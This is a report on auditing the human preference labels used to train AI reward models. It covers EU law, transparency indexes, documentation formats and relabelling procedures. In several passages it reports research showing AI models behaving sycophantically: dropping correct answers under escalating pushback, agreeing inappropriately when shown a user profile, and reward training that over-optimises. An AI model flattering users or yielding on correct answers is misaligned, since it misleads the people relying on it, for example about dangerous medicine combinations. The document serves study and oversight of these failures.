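Although sound labels can produce a bad model in many ways, labelling records are still useful because a failed test of the model rarely identifies the cause. Yang and colleagues could trace sycophancy to particular training stages because the developers of the three models they studied had released versions from each stage and most of the training data. The finished models alone would not have been enough. Without comparable records, a developer whose model endorses dangerous combinations of medicines can't tell whether to look at the demonstrations, the comparisons or the weight given to user feedback.

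Developers who keep records of their labels, and not only the trained model, can also correct those labels later. *RLTHF* trained models on two preference datasets before and after reversing the labels that a model had disagreed with. Training on the altered labels produced the greater improvement on both datasets, although some of the reversals were probably mistakes.

Checking labels can reveal faults that tests of the model miss. Reversing 10% of the labels hardly changed the accuracy of Wu's reward model. But such a batch would almost certainly fail the earlier plan of checking 230 labels and allowing eight errors, provided the reviewer could recognise the errors. Reading the guideline can also expose a missing rule about a rare danger that no test question covers.

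However, records can be misleading. In another experiment, Wu asked 50 people to choose between two answers, then sometimes showed them the rejected answer as if they had picked it. They didn't notice the switch in 91% of 200 cases, and some explained why the answer they had rejected was better. So an annotator's written reason does not prove that they chose for that reason.

### Tests that must accompany the labels

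To test the reward model, the developer needs pairs of answers for each hazard that separate accuracy from style. For medicines, half of the pairs could set a confident wrong answer against a cautious right one, and the other half a cautious wrong answer against a confident right one. A reward model that scores answers by tone would then get half of the pairs wrong, whichever tone it scores higher. For each hazard, the developer should report the reward model's accuracy and the score gaps between paired answers.

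As with a model judge, the developer needs blind human verdicts on new answers during training. If the scores rise but those verdicts do not improve, training has probably begun to over-optimise. When the developer adds a new source of labels, it should also train one version without that source and another with all the planned changes together, to see what each contributes.

Finished models should be tested under the pressure they will meet in use. In one test by Yang and colleagues, a model answered mathematical or medical questions and then faced objections that escalated from a plain contradiction to one with citations. The final versions of the three open models abandoned correct answers in 43 to 68% of cases, which a test that asked each question only once would have missed.

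Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by seven percentage points on average. If a product stores information about its users between conversations, the developer has to test it with that memory switched on. The test should also include users who are right, because otherwise a model that disagrees with everyone would get a perfect score.

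The developer should set the pass marks in advance and repeat the tests after any change to the guideline, the label sources or their weights. If a model then answers 300 randomly chosen questions about dangerous combinations without a dangerous error, the earlier sampling rule supports the claim that it makes such errors on fewer than 1% of these questions. The claim covers only questions and conversations like those in the test, so the developer still has to watch for failures in other kinds after release, using a measure other than whether users liked the answer.

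## What can an outside auditor verify?

An assessor inside a company can ask for any record of how annotators made the labels. An outside auditor, such as a regulator or a customer's safety engineer, can see only what the law entitles them to see and what the developer chooses to show. If the auditor can obtain the labels themselves, they can also look for patterns in the choices and have other people judge the same items again.

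### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for *high-risk systems*, such as software that screens job applicants, and for *general-purpose models*, such as those behind chatbots. Only the rules for high-risk systems mention labelling.

| Provision | What the developer must do or document | Who can demand to see it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 10 (high-risk systems) | Manage training data suitably, including its annotation and labelling, and keep it as free of errors as possible | Market regulators, who can also ask for access to the data | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products |
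| Annex IV (high-risk systems) | Describe the labelling procedures, the origin of the data and how the developer selected it | Market regulators | The same dates |
| Annex XI (general-purpose models) | Describe the type and origin of the data, how the developer obtained and selected it, and methods such as cleaning and filtering | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |

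Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026. It delayed the deadlines for high-risk systems, partly so that companies would have the relevant standards before they must comply, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The timetable for general-purpose models did not change. ComplexDiscovery reports that the AI Office's full enforcement role still began on 2 August 2026. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

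Software sold to pharmacies to check whether two medicines are safe together might be a high-risk system if it counts as a medical device, although a general chatbot does not become one just because someone asks it that question. If the pharmacy software is high-risk, its developer must describe how annotators labelled the data, but neither Article 10 nor Annex IV sets a minimum level of agreement between annotators, a maximum error rate or a form for the labelling guideline. For most standalone high-risk systems, the developer carries out the conformity assessment itself, so no outsider has to read the description before the product goes on sale.

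For the chatbot, Annex XI leaves room for interpretation. Preference labels are training data, so a careful developer would describe how it obtained them, but one that wanted to say little could describe web pages at length and preference labels in a sentence. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models reduces this leeway, because its documentation form covers the methods and resources used to annotate data. Authorities can obtain the completed form on request, but the public is entitled only to a summary of the training content.

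A draft European standard on the quality and governance of datasets, prEN 18284, could provide more detail. If the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it will be presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The German standards body DIN dates the start of the project to September 2024, and no finished version seems to be available yet. The draft's scope includes ways to measure whether a dataset is representative, relevant, complete and correct, though correctness will be awkward to measure for preference labels.

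Two related drafts are further along. ISO/IEC 5259-4, which has a clause on labelling, went through a public enquiry as a possible European standard in early 2025. The enquiry on the draft quality management standard, prEN 18286, ended in January 2026, according to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. prEN 18286 must cover how a company produces and controls the documents Annex IV requires. An auditor who wants guidance now can read CEN-CENELEC's *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* (2024), but that report is an overview of other standards, with no requirements to audit against.

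### What developers disclose

The broadest survey of voluntary disclosure is an annual index. For its latest edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The average was about 41. Three of the indicators concern people who produce training data:

- the five largest sources of new human-generated data;
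- the instructions the developer gives to each of those sources;
- the workers' pay, location and labour protections.

These three indicators belong to a group of 12 on how companies acquire data. Some of the individual results can be inferred from the group scores. For example, AI21 Labs missed only one of the 12, so it must have scored on at least two of these three.

| Company | Points for data acquisition (of 12) | The three indicators on human-generated data |
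|---|---|---|
| IBM | 12 | All three |
| AI21 Labs | 11 | At least two |
| Writer | 7 | Not clear from the group score |
| Google | 4 | Not clear from the group score |
| Meta | 4 | No longer discloses its instructions, which it did in 2024 |
| Anthropic | 3 | Not clear from the group score |
| Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek | 2 each | Not clear from the group score |
| OpenAI | 1 | None for instructions or working conditions |
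| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0 each | None |

The OpenAI entry comes from Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, one of the scored reports behind the index. According to that report, if a vendor deals with the annotators, the index calls for the developer's instructions to the vendor. The vendor may rewrite these before annotators see them, so even a full score does not guarantee that the public has seen the guideline annotators followed. A company can also generally earn a point without disclosing anything if it explains that a contract forbids disclosure.

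None of the 100 indicators covers annotators' qualifications, their agreement with each other or the error rate of their labels. The index measures openness, so a developer could earn the point for publishing a guideline even if it is vague.

The results are somewhat encouraging for auditing by questionnaire. Two scorers working separately agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions, so people can apply criteria like these fairly consistently. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those whose reports the researchers compiled. Some of that gap probably exists because open companies are more willing to take part. But on 59% of the indicators about data, computing and other resources, only companies that wrote their own reports scored at all, which suggests that an auditor who asks will learn things a search would miss.

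System cards add little that an auditor can verify. In its 2025 card for Claude 4, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic named data-labelling services and paid contractors among its sources. Its 2026 cards, described earlier, still mention crowd workers, but none appears to include annotation guidelines, the number of annotators or a figure for annotator agreement.

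### Formats for recording the work

Suitable formats for documenting annotation details already exist, so the lack of one is a poor excuse for omitting them. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, first circulated in 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed a list of questions for anyone who releases a dataset. Croissant, a newer format from the industry consortium MLCommons, stores such information in machine-readable fields. Its responsible AI extension includes several fields on annotation.

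| | Datasheets | Croissant's responsible-AI fields |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline | A general question about how the creators labelled the data | A description of the annotation task and how annotators carried it out, plus the platform |
| Annotators | Who collected the data and how much they were paid | Annotators' demographics and the number of human labels per item |
| Agreement | No specific question, though one asks about errors and noise | How annotators disagreed, and how the creators turned individual labels into final ones |
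| Labels from software | The software used for labelling, if it is available | The tools used for automatic annotation |

The US standards agency NIST has also been preparing a draft on documenting datasets and models, which it intends standards bodies to develop further.

Croissant suits preference labels better than datasheets do, mainly because it has a field on disagreement. An auditor should be able to learn from that field whether a developer dropped the items that annotators disagreed on most. However, most of the fields hold free text, so a developer can write only "trained annotators followed detailed guidelines." An auditor who has the individual labels can check a claim of three labels per item in seconds, but must take the description of the guidelines on trust unless the developer also provides the guidelines themselves.

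Both formats also describe a dataset as a whole, so an auditor still needs the guideline version stored with each label.

### Reading preferences out of the labels

Suppose the auditor has the 10,000 comparisons but no guideline. The choices may still show what annotators tended to reward. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, look for such patterns without deciding in advance what to look for. Their method has three steps:

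1. A program converts each answer into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that represents its content, and subtracts one answer's list from the other's. A *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network, then learns to describe these differences with 32 features, of which about four apply to a typical pair.
2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". A second model applies that description to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if the results match its measured values better than chance would explain.
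3. A regression estimates how each feature affects the chance that annotators choose an answer, after allowing for length.

The formula in the third step resembles the one used to fit a reward model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + βz + γℓ)))

Here z is how much more of the feature answer A has than answer B, and ℓ is the difference in length. The numbers α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to the labels. A positive β means annotators tended to choose answers with more of the feature.

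The results differ sharply between datasets. The table shows how much a feature raised or lowered an answer's chance of winning, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2022) | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |
| Anthropic (2022) | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
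| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |

An auditor could act on several of these findings. Many developers mix Anthropic's data with Chatbot Arena's. Anthropic's annotators favoured refusing unethical requests, while Chatbot Arena's users disliked refusals and often voted for toxic content instead. When Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful Chatbot Arena examples, a reward model's safety score rose by 37% without reducing general performance.

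In the first row, annotators tended to reject answers that expressed uncertainty, even though Anthropic's written guidance told them that admitting to having no current information was a good answer. They may have ignored the guidance, but an auditor would have to read the items to tell, because the feature combines honest uncertainty with evasion and the researchers had removed questions with objectively correct answers.

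The features captured about two-thirds of what a full reward model could predict about people's choices. In one dataset, annotators had explained their choices in writing. At least one of the four features active in a pair matched the explanation 60% of the time, compared with 33% for four features that did not apply. Three outside researchers rated 41 of 47 features as helpful. These results are good support for using the method to find leads, though the features miss about a third of what the reward model can predict.

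*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes an alternative that produces a short list of written principles from the labels. A model then tries to reproduce the annotators' choices from the list alone. The list looks more like an annotation guideline, so it is easy to compare with the one the annotators were given, but it is also easier to mistake for that guideline, even though different lists can reproduce the same choices about equally well.

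The first two steps of Movva and colleagues' method need no labels, so an auditor can also use them to check what a dataset can measure. If both answers in every medical pair are equally cautious, for example, annotators can't teach the reward model anything about caution, however good the guideline is. The annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations about values, but the answers varied in different ways. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed in style, tone and willingness to engage. For Community Alignment, one model had to write four answers with diverse values, and these differed more in content.

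### What the labels cannot show

The method finds features that correlate with annotators' choices, but those features are not necessarily the reasons for the choices. For example, a preference for direct answers could come from a guideline that rewards them, from annotators' own taste, or from a model that did the labelling. The choices could be identical in all three cases, but the developer would need to fix something different in each.

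It also cannot establish that a choice was wrong. Movva and colleagues excluded questions with correct answers partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. In the medicines item, embeddings might capture that one answer is confident and the other hedged, but not that the confident one is dangerous.

Rare problems are also hard to detect with this method. Each feature that Movva and colleagues list occurs in at least 4% of a dataset's pairs. In the earlier example, only 90 of the 10,000 comparisons, or 0.9%, contained one answer with a medical error. The autoencoder has just 32 features to describe every difference in the batch, so none of them would probably represent medical errors. An auditor could run the method on the 600 medical items separately, but that is a small number to learn from, and pharmacists could read them all instead.

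### Why developers refuse, and what an auditor can offer

Companies usually cite trade secrecy when refusing to disclose information. For 27 of the 100 indicators in the transparency index, Anthropic's entry is the same sentence about protecting its competitive advantages and intellectual property. Google gave more specific reasons, including that details of its training data could help someone to poison it. Some secrecy is justified, because gold items stop working once annotators can look them up, and a detailed list of what a model should refuse could help people phrase requests to get around it. But these are reasons to withhold the information from the public, not from an auditor bound by confidentiality. IBM scored on every indicator about the resources behind its model, which is evidence that a company can disclose much more and stay in business, though IBM's customers are mostly other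 companies that ask for such assurances.

An auditor can check who judged which items using codes, qualifications and dates, without most of the information that raises concerns about annotators' privacy. Removing names may not be enough in a small team, where "the Finnish-speaking pharmacist" might identify one person. The auditor can report results only for groups above a minimum size, and check identities only for a sample, under supervision at the vendor.

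*Subcontracting* is the hardest obstacle in practice because the developer may not hold the records. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinational companies, counted almost 500 firms in AI data collection and labelling. In 2025, Amazon, Google and Meta refused to disclose which annotation services they used. A developer can solve this by writing audit rights into its contract with the vendor and requiring the vendor to include the same rights in any subcontract. Without those terms, an auditor could examine the developer's guideline and never see the version that annotators received.

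*Security incidents* at vendors give developers another reason to be cautious. In June 2025, Business Insider reported that Scale AI had left project documents for clients including Google, Meta and xAI in publicly accessible Google Docs, along with some contractors' personal details. The 2026 breach at Mercor, described earlier, raised similar concerns. Each time an auditor takes a copy of the labels, there is one more place they could leak from. It is safer for the auditor to work on the developer's systems and take away only the results.

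These incidents also strengthen the case for an audit. If outsiders could access a guideline or the labels, the auditor should check whether anyone could have changed them.

### An audit by relabelling

Reading records cannot reveal whether the labels follow the guideline. For that, the auditor needs an independent panel to judge a sample again. One workable procedure would be:

1. The developer computes a *cryptographic hash* of the labels and of every guideline version, and gives it to the auditor. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so the developer can't tidy up the data later.
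2. Only then does the auditor draw a random sample, for example 300 items from the whole batch and 200 of the 600 medical ones.
3. The auditor recruits the panel, trains its members on the guideline and tests them.
4. Three members judge each item without seeing the original label. They cite the clause that decided their choice, or record that no clause does.
5. An adjudicator reviews every mismatch, and the developer can respond before the auditor reports the results.

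If 25 of the 600 medical labels are wrong, the separate medical sample would contain about eight of them, and the general sample would probably contain one or none.

The mismatches are not a count of errors by the original annotators, because the panel makes mistakes as well. If every item has a right answer and the two groups err independently, then:

match rate = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

Here a is the share of original labels that are correct, and b is the share of the panel's majority labels that are correct. If a is 90% and b is 97%, the two sets of labels match on 87.6% of items. A sample of 300 would then have about 37 mismatches, of which 29 are errors in the original labels and 8 are errors by the panel. The adjudicator has to decide which label is wrong in each case. On about one more item, both labels would be wrong and match, so the error would go unnoticed. If the panel shares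 the original annotators' biases, many more errors will go unnoticed this way.

The auditor also has to establish that the developer used these labels to train the model. The hash shows only that the file has not changed since the developer supplied it. Training logs that contain the same hash would help, if the developer created them during training. With access to the reward model, the auditor could check whether it predicts these labels better than comparable ones it has never seen, as models often do with their training data. Neither check would reveal whether the developer also used a second, undisclosed batch of labels.

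What a match means depends on which of Coyne's three roles the annotators had.

| Role | Who should be on the panel | What a high match rate supports | What a mismatch may mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension (judging for the developer) | Newcomers who know only the written guideline | The guideline is clear enough for strangers to reproduce the labels | An error, a gap in the guideline or an unwritten rule |
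| Evidence about a fact | Qualified people with a named reference work | The labels are accurate | An error by one side, which the reference work can settle |
| Evidence about a community's views | A new representative sample of that community | The original shares were about right | Chance, a biased sample or a change in opinion |
| Authority (deciding by right) | No panel can replace the original group | The decision did not depend much on who took part | Another group would have decided differently |

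To check extension, the developer's own staff should judge some of the same items without seeing the labels. If they match the original labels on 95% of items and the panel matches on only 80%, the original annotators probably knew something the guideline leaves out, as those in Anthropic's Slack channel did in 2022. The labels may be exactly what the developer wanted, but an outsider can't verify them from the documents. If the panel matches well and the staff do not, the annotators followed a guideline that fails to express the developer's aims.

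Relabelling establishes the most about factual questions, provided that the panel records the accurate answer separately from the one the guideline favours. For example, a pharmacist might find that an answer about medicines follows the guideline but is dangerous. A panel that reported only its match rate would then have approved a faulty guideline.

An auditor needs larger panels to check labels that record people's views. If 60% of the 200 people in the original survey found B's warnings patronising, and 52% of a new panel of 200 did, the difference could easily be due to chance. When the original batch has only one label per item, the auditor has to compare averages over groups of similar items.

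If the annotators had the authority to decide, a second panel cannot overrule them. The auditor can verify only the procedure, from how the group was chosen to how its votes were counted. A new vote with different people would show how much the outcome depended on who voted, but a different result would not prove the first decision wrong.
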